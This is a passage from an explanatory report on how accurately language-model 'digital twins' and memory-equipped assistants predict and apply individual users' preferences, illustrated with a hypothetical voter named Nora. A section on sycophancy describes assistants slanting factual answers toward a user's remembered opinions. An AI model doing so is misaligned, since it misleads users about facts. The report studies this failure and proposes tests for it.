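The twins recovered about 32% of the stable variation in people's general tendencies, but only 10% in their question-specific views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 88% and 58%. An agent can't use earlier answers to predict Nora's view of a new ballot measure, because she has never answered a question about it. But the comparison shows that her view of a particular measure can be stable and predictable even when a twin fails to predict it.

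Participants in Peng and colleagues' studies answered each question only once, so the researchers could not directly measure noise in the answers. If the stable share of the answers was the same as in Twin-2K-500, the digital twins recovered about 9% of people's question-specific views.

This pattern makes sense because a personality test shows what someone is like in general, which helps predict their answer to a particular question only if the two are related. If what is stable about a person is mostly their views on specific questions, a long record of Nora's character is less useful than a few facts about her street.

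### Richer personas and fine-tuning

Developers might hope to solve the problem with more data about each person. Using Peng and colleagues' studies, Ahn and colleagues compared predictions from GPT-4.1 with four amounts of personal information:

| Information about the person | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Demographics | 2.2% |
| A psychological summary | 2.5% |
| The full record | 4.4% |

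The full record doubled the score from demographics alone, a real gain that barely showed in the accuracy figures, but the twins still scored far below the likely ceiling. With the full record, GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models scored between 2.2% and 3.4%. GPT-4.1's score fell to 3.1% when its answers included the usual random variation, so the ranking of the models isn't very reliable. The newer models had no clear advantage in this comparison, though none of the models tested is the latest as of October 2026, and later ones may do better.

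When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its predictions varied more like human answers but matched individual participants less well. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, while the variance it explained through question-specific views fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. Its average answers also became less accurate, with the typical error in an item mean rising from 8.6 points to 20.3. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced the variance explained through question-specific views even more, from 5.7 points to 0.5.

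These were only two attempts, and Peng and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, which may explain some of the damage. The results from SocSci210 point to a more general problem, that a model can improve greatly on the studies it was trained on without improving on new ones. One version of Qwen2.5, trained on 170 of the studies, explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in those studies but 0.7% in the 40 it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.5% and 1.8% respectively. A company that tested its fine-tuned model only on familiar studies would not have detected the problem.

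### A regression as a reference

Ahn and colleagues also used *ridge regression* to estimate how much useful information the personal records contained. This standard statistical method gives each piece of information a weight and keeps the weights small to avoid treating coincidences as patterns. For each question, they fitted the regression to the records and answers of four-fifths of the participants, then used it to predict how far each remaining participant's answer would be from the average.

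The regression explained 9.0% of the variance in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with the twins' 4.4% and 5.3%. However, the regression was fitted to hundreds of other people's answers, which could show, for example, that those who dislike spending money also tend to reject a certain product. The twins could infer such connections only from general knowledge. Ahn and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a reference for what the records contain, not as a competitor.

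The regression serves as a reference, showing that the records contain more information than the twins used. It also suggests that the records themselves are a limitation, since even with other people's answers to learn from, it reached only about a quarter of the 61.2% ceiling in Twin-2K-500. A more flexible method might find more, but some of the missing information probably isn't in the records.

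For a ballot measure, a company could ask a few thousand users how they plan to vote, fit such a regression to their answers and records, and apply it to Nora's records. That might predict her vote better than asking a language model to imagine being her, but the company would have to repeat the survey for each new measure.

### What an accuracy report should contain

A report on how well a system predicts individuals should include at least six things. Most of the results for Peng and colleagues' twins are available from Ahn and colleagues' analysis:

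| Item | Error it guards against | Result for the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Looking up an answer | 133 questions from new studies |
| Item-mean baseline | Crediting the model for typical answers | Accuracy of 75.8, compared with 76.9 for the item mean |
| Demographics-only baseline | Crediting it for typical answers within a group | R² of 4.4%, compared with 2.2% for demographics |
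| Shuffled-person check | Crediting it for answers that would suit anyone | R² of at most 0.04% after shuffling |
| Retest ceiling | Blaming it for people's inconsistency | About 61%, borrowed from Twin-2K-500 |
| Uncertainty | Mistaking luck for skill | Gain in R² from the full record of 3.9 to 4.8 points |

A question can be a poor test even when the model has not seen the person's answer. For instance, the model may have read about a famous experiment during training. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly tended to stick with a preselected option in a classic version of an experiment, but not in a new version. A held-out question can also be nearly the same as one the person has already answered. If Nora has said she supports building more homes, predicting that she favours "increasing the housing supply" shows very little.

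Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested for this with a simple program that uses only wording. For each hidden question, it chooses the answer most similar in meaning to one the person has already given. They compared it with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small on two surveys about vehicles. In the survey on light electric vehicles, the language models had no clear advantage over the program when given only about 20% of a person's answers. The models beat the program in the survey on automated vehicles, but that survey's data are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

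A demographics-only baseline can be a language model with a short persona or a statistical model fitted to real answers. The second kind is harder to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics, and with more sophisticated statistical models. The language models received the same demographic facts. On American social attitudes, they at best equalled the table. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. They had no richer personal records, so these results don't show that a twin would also do worse.

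The shuffled-person check reassigns each prediction to someone else and scores it again. If the score barely changes, the predictions weren't personal. Ahn and colleagues reassigned the twins' predictions 10,000 times within each study, and R² never exceeded 0.036%. The original R² of 4.4% was weak, but it depended on matching the predictions to the right people.

Uncertainty estimates should account for the number of people as well as the number of answers, because one person's answers tend to be related. A common method is to draw a random sample of the participants, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives a plausible range. When researchers compare an assistant with a baseline, they should score both on the same sample each time.

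The range of plausible match rates for a single user can be wide. If an agent correctly predicted 40 of Nora's 50 test votes, its match rate would be 80%, but its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. If always predicting the city's majority vote would have matched 75% of her votes, she couldn't yet be confident that the agent's predictions reflected anything particular to her.

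## What studies of digital twins have found

Studies of digital twins disagree about how accurate they are. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated about 1,000 people and initially reported a normalised accuracy of 85%. Two years later, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reported that the twins built by Peng and colleagues were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot. Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams used different questions, scores and comparisons.

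### Interviews and questionnaires

Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects ranging from their childhoods to their views on race. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

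The 85% comes from the original version of the paper, which used GPT-4o. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and also tests simulations that received the person's other survey answers. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, simulations based on the interview alone matched the person's answer exactly 69.4% of the time. Adding the survey answers raised this to 72.8%. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, and dividing by that figure gives normalised accuracies of 87% and 92%.

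Much shorter interviews might work almost as well. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Simulations given just demographic facts scored 60.4%.

Toubia and colleagues built their twins from questionnaires and had them predict answers to the decision-making experiments in Twin-2K-500. The twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% when normalised. Toubia and colleagues scored how close each prediction came, whereas Park and colleagues counted exact matches, so these figures are not directly comparable with the similar ones from the original interview study. On a five-point scale, a twin that answers 4 when the person answers 5 scores 0.75 for closeness but 0 under exact matching.

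There are other reasons to be cautious about the 88% figure. Peng and colleagues point out that the first test of these twins didn't compare them with personas based only on demographics, and that the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues tested twins from the same survey in a harder way in 19 new studies, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The team registered its plans in advance and measured 164 outcomes among 1,784 of the original participants, including whether people would share a particular article and how they felt about algorithms that screen job applicants.

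The correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20 across the 164 outcomes, but it was positive for 157 of them and statistically significant for 97 after correction for multiple testing. The twins therefore captured some of the differences between people, although twins built from full records were not significantly more accurate than those built from demographics alone.

The next table compares these results with the latest ones from the interviews. The mega-study did not repeat its questions, so its normalised figures use the retest score of 0.817 from Twin-2K-500. Because the tasks differed, the true figures could be higher or lower.

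| Basis for the prediction | General Social Survey: exact matches | Normalised | Mega-study: closeness | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35.0% | 44% | 0.629 | 77% |
| No personal information | 59.3% | 75% | 0.734 | 90% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.746 | 91% |
| Fullest personal record | 72.8% | 92% | 0.748 | 92% |

For the General Social Survey, "no personal information" means predicting the most common answer for everyone, and for the mega-study it means asking GPT-4.1 without describing the person.

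Both teams could have reported a normalised accuracy of 92%, but in the mega-study a model given no information about the person would have reached 90%. On the General Social Survey, models given a person's full record closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers, while models given demographics closed about 5% of it.

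### Why personal records helped in one study

Adding the full record to demographics raised the score by 12.4 percentage points in one study and by almost nothing in the other. This is probably because the interviews and survey answers in the study with the larger gain were more closely related to the questions the simulations had to answer. The difference in scoring method can't explain the gap.

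Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but estimate that the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The survey answers came from the same questionnaire as the test questions, which again made the task easier than predicting reactions to something new.

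The economic games support this explanation, because they used the same people, model and personal records. On a scale of 0 to 1, simulations with only demographics missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and those with survey answers and two-hour interviews about people's lives missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The interviews didn't improve the predictions, although there was room to improve, since people's own later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

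Simulations built from the fullest record of each person had a correlation of 0.86 with people's personality trait scores, compared with 0.73 for simulations built from demographics alone. The researchers appear to have calculated these correlations across each person's five traits, so they partly reflect what most people's personalities have in common. The size of the errors is more informative. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average error was 0.65 with demographics alone, the same as predicting the average for everyone, and 0.47 with the fullest record. People's own two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.30.

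The use of newer models probably explains less of the disagreement. GPT-4o had already produced the 85% figure, and Peng and colleagues found no overall improvement when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the mega-study's questions would be a more direct test, but nobody has done that yet.

The encouraging results also come from people with a financial interest in the technology. Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and another co-author holds shares in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards. Academics can apply for access to the survey answers and the simulations' predictions, but the interviews are private, so outside researchers can't fully repeat the work.

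### Five ways the twins differed from people

Peng and colleagues identified five patterns, which they call distortions, in their digital twins' errors. Park and colleagues then tested their own simulations for the same distortions.

*Insufficient individuation* means that the twins were too much alike. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than people's did. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of their human counterparts (0.252).

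Random variation in people's answers accounts for some of that 0.252, but a simulation can pass a similar test. When given a person's interviews and survey answers, Park and colleagues' simulations agreed with that person on 73% of questions and with a generic simulation on 64%. When given only demographics, they agreed with the person on 61% and with the generic simulation on 75%.

*Stereotyping* means relying too heavily on a person's demographic group. The mega-study's twins had hundreds of other answers to draw on, yet they differed from the demographics-only versions by just 0.132. On the General Social Survey, by contrast, the fullest simulations matched the person's answers 3.6 percentage points more often than they matched a prediction from demographics.

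*Representation bias* means that accuracy varied between groups. The mega-study's twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. This might be partly because some groups answer more consistently than others. In Park and colleagues' sample, the best and worst educational groups differed by 3.5 percentage points in how often they repeated their own answers. The gap in accuracy between educational groups fell from 6.9 points with demographics to 2.7 with the fullest record, but the gap between religious attendance groups grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

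The twins' answers showed *ideological biases*. They were more likely than people to say that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They were also more comfortable with algorithmic hiring and found targeted advertising less intrusive. These biases don't lean simply left or right, and Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in their fullest simulations. But DAPLab, the Columbia group behind Twin-2K-500, reports elsewhere that richer persona descriptions made simulated answers more progressive, so more detail about Nora would not necessarily remove such a bias.

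*Hyper-rationality* means that the twins' answers were too well informed and too logical. For instance, they showed more knowledge of fees and surcharges than their human counterparts' answers did. The twins also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which people like an option more when a similar but clearly worse one is added. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' simulations favoured the choices that earn the most money too strongly, and richer records made no difference. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins might be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of their users. Such a twin could suit someone who wanted an agent to follow the trustee standard, but it would be poorly suited to voting as she would.

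### Political questions

The evidence on politics seems mixed. In the mega-study, correlations between twins and people were lower for political outcomes than for others. But in Ahn and colleagues' reanalysis of predictions for Twin-2K-500, the twins did far better on policy questions than on the rest.

The twins predicted people's question-specific views much better on policy questions than on others. On ten questions about support for particular policies, such as more deportations, stable question-specific views made up 55.7% of the variance in deviations from the average answer. The twins' predictions of those views accounted for 13.4 percentage points, or about a quarter of that share. On 29 questions outside the policy task, such views made up 49.7% of the variance, and the twins' predictions accounted for 0.4 points, or less than 1% of that share.

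This contrast looks larger because it is measured in explained variance, which is roughly the square of a correlation. The 13.4 and 0.4 points correspond to correlations of about 0.37 and 0.06, which reduces the ratio from more than thirty to about six. The correlation is still much higher for policy questions, so the choice of measure alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

A more important difference is that the teams compared the political questions with different kinds of questions. The 29 other questions in Twin-2K-500 came from experiments on judgement, such as estimating the chance that a stranger is an engineer. A person's personality and politics have little bearing on such estimates. The mega-study compared political outcomes with questions on topics including personality, conflict and technology, and its twins did relatively well on those three topics. Twins could therefore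 predict policy views better than they predict answers to judgement questions, but less well than they predict answers about personality.

The political questions probably differed as well. The twins' records included each person's party and ideology, which are good predictors of views on deportations. The mega-study also asked about less familiar topics, such as how people regard someone who donates to both parties, which party and ideology may predict less well.

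For a voting agent, the 13.4 points are the most encouraging result from Twin-2K-500, because the questions resemble those on a ballot. But about three-quarters of people's stable, question-specific views on those policies remain unexplained. It would help to know whether a twin given only a person's party and ideology would do nearly as well. If so, the rest of the record would add little, and Nora's agent would have trouble with a housing measure that divides her party.

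### Following the persona too closely

A language model given descriptions of two women of the same age, income and politics is likely to answer a question about housing the same way for both, even if they disagree. Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured this tendency in *Answering the persona, not the person*, using the European Social Survey. They described the background and personal values of 500 people from each of 28 countries to two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models then answered 15 attitude questions on each person's behalf.

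Suchecki and Florès estimated how much of the variation in answers depended on the persona description. It was 19% for real people, 62% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini, with the models' figures also measured against the total variation in people's answers. The researchers call this *over-determination*, because the description determines a model's answers far more than a person's.

They also used the survey to estimate the typical answer for someone with each persona, and compared it with the answers of the models and of the people themselves:

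| Source of answers | Correlation with the typical answer for the persona | Correlation with the real person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| The real person | 0.44 | |

Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer, so the typical answer would have predicted them better than either model did. The models had a harder task, because the estimate of the typical answer drew on other people's replies to the same questions. Still, the result means that the models not only lacked personal detail but also made wrong inferences from the detail they had.

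They relied heavily on a few of those details. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. When the researchers removed the most influential detail from the persona, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. If Nora deleted a note about her environmental views, her twin might base more of its answers on her party.

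Asking the model the same question again doesn't recover the individual differences that a persona misses. The variation across repeated answers for the same persona was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the persona couldn't explain. If Nora's twin says yes to the housing measure ten times out of ten, it may therefore be giving the answer the model consistently gives for people like her, and its consistency is no evidence that she would say yes.

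Park and colleagues found that simulations overstated how closely people's attitudes followed their general ideology, though less so when given richer records. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for simulations based on demographics and 0.38 for simulations that used interviews and survey answers. Even with a long record, a twin would tend to exaggerate how reliably Nora's general politics predicts her view on a particular measure.

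### Replacing survey respondents

Even flawed twins might let researchers survey fewer people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) defines *statistical substitutability* as the extent to which twins can do this while keeping the study's conclusions about people valid.

They build on *prediction-powered inference*, which combines real answers with predictions. Suppose a city wants to know the average support for the housing measure. It gets predictions for many residents and asks a smaller sample for their real answers. It then corrects the average prediction using the difference between the real and predicted answers in that sample.

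The correction can remove a bias that affects everyone, such as predictions that are always 20 points too high. How many real answers the city can save depends on the correlation between predictions and answers across people, *r*. With an unlimited number of predictions and the best possible weighting, the standard formula is

effective number of respondents = real respondents / (1 − *r*²)

At the mega-study's average correlation of 0.20, a survey of 1,000 people would be about as precise as an ordinary survey of 1,042. At a correlation of 0.7, it would be about as precise as an ordinary survey of 1,960. In practice, the city would have to estimate the best weighting from its sample, which could cancel out a small gain in precision.

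Wang and colleagues applied this approach to 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500. The digital twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal information improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of people needed.

The researchers then tried a more favourable case, a study of how American partisans think the other party sees them. Party membership is directly relevant to that question, unlike to many of the earlier tasks, but the savings were still unreliable. The Twin-2K-500 participants had not answered these questions themselves, so the researchers also had to assume that a correction estimated from one group would work for another.

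Digital twins can therefore match a group's average without predicting individuals, and biased twins can still be useful if they rank people correctly. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in five experiments. The effects in their fullest simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but were typically about five times too large. A researcher could use those simulations to help decide which experiment to run, but she would recruit too few people if she relied on the simulated effect size to plan it.

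### Predicting answers to new questions

Unlike a regression, digital twins can answer a question nobody has answered before, an advantage that low accuracy scores can hide.

Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a conventional model they trained separately for each outcome on the same personal records and real answers from some of the participants. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29, which also suggests that the records themselves were limited.

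Park and colleagues' fullest simulations compared more favourably on the General Social Survey, where they scored 72.8%, about the same as a conventional model (72.6%) that had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. When the researchers trained a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers, interviews and surveys, it scored 75.2%. With only demographics in place of the interviews and surveys, the same training gave 62.2%, so most of the improvement over always guessing the most common answer depended on detailed information about each person.

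If the mega-study's results generalise, digital twins would be most useful for predicting users' views on a newly written ballot measure before a company has surveyed a few hundred of them.

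## Whether assistants apply preferences consistently across contexts

An assistant could do well on a questionnaire about Nora and still serve her badly, because she rarely asks it to state her preferences. She asks it to plan a dinner or draft an email, and it has to work out which of her preferences matter for the task. It can fail in four ways:

| Failure | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't recall the preference | Nora mentioned a peanut allergy in March. In June she asks whether she has any food allergies, and the assistant doesn't know. |
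| It recalls the preference but doesn't act on it | The assistant can name the allergy when she asks, but recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. |
| It applies the preference where it doesn't belong | Nora loves spicy food. She wants a menu for her father, who is recovering from stomach surgery, and the assistant suggests a vindaloo. |
| It applies a preference she has abandoned | Nora used to love late concerts. She now starts work at six in the morning, and the assistant still recommends them. |

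Each failure needs its own remedy. A better memory search might help an assistant recall the forgotten allergy, but it would not help Nora's father and might even make the vindaloo more likely.

### Remembering a preference and acting on it

Many memory tests check only whether an assistant can recall a fact. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested both recall and use of the same preference. The study used 50 invented users with 20 preferences each, and placed each preference in one of the user's conversations. For a pollen allergy, for example, one question asked whether the user had seasonal allergies, while a separate request asked for a spring picnic spot and packing list without mentioning the allergy. GPT-5 judged the replies. A picnic reply passed if it took the allergy into account better than the tested model's reply without memory.

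The researchers tested 16 systems. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude 4.6 Sonnet each received the user's whole history. The other 12 searched or summarised the history, and all used GPT-4o-mini to write the replies.

Even Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best of the 16 systems, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. The gap between recall and use was widest for older models. GPT-4o recalled every health preference that users had stated outright, but acted on only 18.5% of them. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 98.8% and acted on 87.5% of those. On average across the systems, health preferences were used least often, but Claude was an exception.

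Recall depended heavily on how the preference had come up. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of preferences that users had stated outright, 80.9% of those it had to infer from a conversation on a related topic, and only 56.1% of those that appeared as a side detail in some other task, such as an email the user wanted polished. Because Nora's record consists largely of errands, much of the evidence about her comes from such side details.

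Memory software can narrow the gap between recall and use. Mem0, a program that saves short facts from conversations, raised the share of recalled preferences that GPT-4o-mini acted on from 16.3% to 54.6%. The researchers then took the 722 cases in which the Mem0 system had recalled a preference but failed to act on it, and gave the model progressively more help:

| What it took to fix the reply | Share of cases |
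|---|---|
| Supplying the conversation that contained the preference | 30.7% |
| Stating the preference outright | 53.0% |
| Neither worked | 16.2% |

In most cases, the model could use the preference once someone had stated it explicitly. A developer might make the assistant much more consistent by having it save "has a pollen allergy" instead of the email in which the user mentioned sneezing.

The pass rule may understate how often assistants served the user well. If the standard reply already suggested an indoor picnic, a reply that took the allergy into account could improve on it only a little. However, the test was easier than real life because each preference appeared in only one conversation and the researchers had removed any entries that contradicted it.

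### When a preference does not apply

An assistant that acted on every preference it remembered would do well on that test and still annoy its users. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests for this by changing the situation while keeping the preference and the request the same. In one example, an invented user accepts only coffee brewed by hand from single-origin beans, and wants advice on which drink to buy at a market stall. The user's wristband has enough credit for a pour-over in one version, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

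The benchmark contains 1,227 such pairs. Eight models first chose between four prepared replies, then wrote their own replies without seeing any options. A model succeeded on a pair only if it used the preference where it applied and set it aside where it didn't. Results for four of the models were as follows:

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable replies in both situations | Used the preference in both written replies |
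|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the cheap house coffee when it was one of the prepared replies. When it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the house coffee and get coffee at another shop later. It may have done better with the prepared replies because they included the option of setting the user's preference aside. This is mildly encouraging for voting agents, since choosing yes or no on a ballot is more like picking a prepared reply than writing one.

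Lu and colleagues scored written replies strictly. A reply failed if it relied on the preference, even implicitly, in the wrong situation, and they excluded pairs in which a reply offered both options without committing to one. Some coffee lovers would also be happy to wait for a better cup. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on when the preference applied in a sample of 200 pairs, but they saw revised versions of the situations and were not the users whose preferences were in question.

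Filtering memories by topic doesn't solve the problem, because a preference about coffee is relevant to any request for coffee. One such filter marked the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs. A stricter prompt, which told GPT-6 Astra to distinguish whether a preference was true from whether it applied, raised the share of pairs with two suitable written replies from 17.9% to 26.8%. On the multiple-choice task, though, the same instruction made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference where it belonged.

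PairPref covers preferences about content, such as what to drink or watch. BenchPreS, a related 2026 benchmark that Lu and colleagues describe, tests how assistants handle style preferences when formal norms apply. For example, a user who enjoys jokes and emoji in her chats probably doesn't want them in a letter to a court.

The same kind of mistake could affect a vote. Nora may want a quiet street for herself and still think the city should allow larger buildings. An assistant that had learned her taste in flats could easily mistake it for her view on zoning.

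### When a preference has changed

Preferences also change over time, often without the user saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) generates six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Some life events change a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. One user likes to explore ideas through Socratic questions, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model must choose from five replies, one of which suits her current preference and another her old one.

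Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, answering 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers kept only questions that five other models had answered wrongly without the history, so a model that ignores the history and falls back on what most people would like will tend to do worse than chance.

All 25 models chose the user's old preference in more than 25% of their wrong answers, the share expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The difference was statistically significant for 23 of them. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding the right conversation was not their main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

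However, it isn't always clear that a model should have known better. A new chief executive might want more time to explore ideas, not less. Only some of the histories include later conversations that reveal the new preference. A sensible assistant that was unsure would ask, but a multiple-choice test can't reward that. Assuming the old preference still holds may also be reasonable, since Li and colleagues set the chance that a life event changes any preferences at only 15%.

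That figure is based on a study of 160 real people, who completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. Participants named something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again at the next survey. For 17.5% of the 470 events analysed, between two and five of the six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change may be noise in repeated answers, but an assistant should probably still treat a life event as a reason to check. If Nora mentions selling her car, her assistant should ask whether she still worries about parking before using that worry to predict her vote.

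### Real users and their own memories

*Know It, Act on It*, *PairPref* and *HorizonBench* all test models on invented users or situations. Researchers can therefore set the correct answer and change one thing at a time, which makes the benchmarks useful for comparing systems and locating failures. They are a poor guide to how often real people would run into those failures, because there is no real user to confirm that a reply marked wrong was unwanted. The human surveys behind *HorizonBench* make the amount of change more realistic, but the conversations and correct answers are still synthetic.

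*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test with 87 real ChatGPT users. They compared two answers to questions they had previously asked, one written with access to their own memories and one without. The instructions to the model varied:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
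| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The results also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (59.5% to 30.7%). The researchers had picked comparisons in which memory changed the answer substantially, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. When ten participants repeated some of the comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

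AI judges chose the answers with memory substantially more often than users did. A company that relied on such a judge could conclude that its personalisation was working when users would prefer answers without it. This matters less for Feng and colleagues' results, because they used GPT-5 to check whether a reply reflected a particular preference, not to choose the better reply. Human annotators mostly agreed with its judgements.

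### Agreement at the cost of accuracy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and memory gives the model more information about what that is. Suppose Nora asks whether a housing measure would lower rents. An assistant that remembers she wants more homes built might describe the evidence that it would and leave out the doubts. Her preferences should affect which consequences the assistant discusses first and how much detail it gives, but the facts about rents are the same for every user.

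Researchers now treat sycophancy in assistants with memory as a distinct failure of memory use. Lu and colleagues list two 2026 benchmarks that test for it, OP-Bench and PersistBench. Asking users which answer they prefer would be a bad way to detect it, because people may well like being agreed with.

A better test is to ask the same factual questions with and without the user's opinions in memory. Suppose an assistant gets 90 out of 100 right without them and 80 with them. If nearly all the extra errors favour the user's side, the memory is probably making the assistant agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Replacing the opinions with opposite ones would then show whether the errors switch sides.

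Sycophancy could also distort a voting agent's evidence about what its user prefers. If a slanted account of the measure made Nora more enthusiastic about it, the assistant would record that enthusiasm as her preference and be even more likely to slant its next answer.

### Testing an agent's own consistency

Nora's answers may vary for reasons of her own, but an agent can add variation that has nothing to do with her. To find it, a tester can change something that shouldn't affect the decision and see whether the decision changes:

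| Change | Example for the housing measure | What a different vote would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Ask ten times in separate sessions | The agent's choice is partly random |
| Reword it | "Allow up to four homes on a plot" or "end the limit of one home per plot, up to a maximum of four" | The wording influences the choice |
| Reorder the options | List no before yes | The agent favours a position in the list |
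| Change the surrounding conversation | Ask after a chat about recipes, then after one about a film | Unrelated text influences the choice |
| Change the model version | Run the same tests after an update | The company's update changed Nora's vote |

Asking the same question repeatedly is the weakest of these tests, because developers can set many models to give their most likely answer nearly every time, and a model set this way passes almost automatically. If the answers can vary, ten yeses in a row still don't rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a chance of up to about 26% that the next answer will be no (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

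The order of options matters when an agent shops, as well as when it votes. Suppose an agent is choosing between three suitable brands of detergent for Nora, and a tester rotates the list so that each brand appears equally often in each position. If the agent buys one brand 80% of the time when it is at the top, 50% when it is in the middle and 20% when it is at the bottom, the average of 50% doesn't show the strong effect of position. A shop could then influence Nora's purchases by rearranging its page. The tester should repeat the trials with another model, since two models could favour different brands or positions even with the same record of Nora's tastes.

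*Plausible but Not Valid*, the 2026 audit of synthetic survey respondents, shows how much such details can matter. The auditors had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as real Lithuanian employees, using 11 facts about each person and their workplace. They then varied the conditions:

- *Language.* Switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, on scales of five or seven points. Repeating the questionnaire unchanged moved it by 0.05.
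- *Surrounding text.* Five models also answered the questionnaire in separate parts, so they could no longer see what they had answered earlier. Their answers changed noticeably, and Llama 4 Maverick's changed the most.
- *Reasoning.* Of six models given more time to reason, only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 changed their answers by clearly more than repetition would explain.
- *Model version.* On the audit's measure of similarity to human answers, where 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.79 and the newer Opus 4.8 scored 0.74.

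Where an assistant's memories appear can also affect how often it wrongly applies a preference. In the multiple-choice part of PairPref, Qwen 3.8 Max did so 20.3% of the time when the memories came as a list and 27.1% of the time when the same memories appeared in earlier conversation.

A tester should also make some changes that ought to alter the decision, such as raising the limit from four homes to forty, because an agent that votes yes on everything would pass every test in the table.

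### Why consistency is not fidelity

An agent can be very consistent and still be wrong about its user. As part of the same audit, 31 models answered for the same panel of about 30 people up to 20 times. The auditors scored how well each model repeated itself, with 1 as perfect repetition. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93, compared with 0.78 for people in earlier published studies, and 23 of the 31 models at least matched the human figure. But the models that repeated themselves best were not necessarily the ones whose answers looked most human:

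| Source of answers | Repeatability | Similarity to human answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
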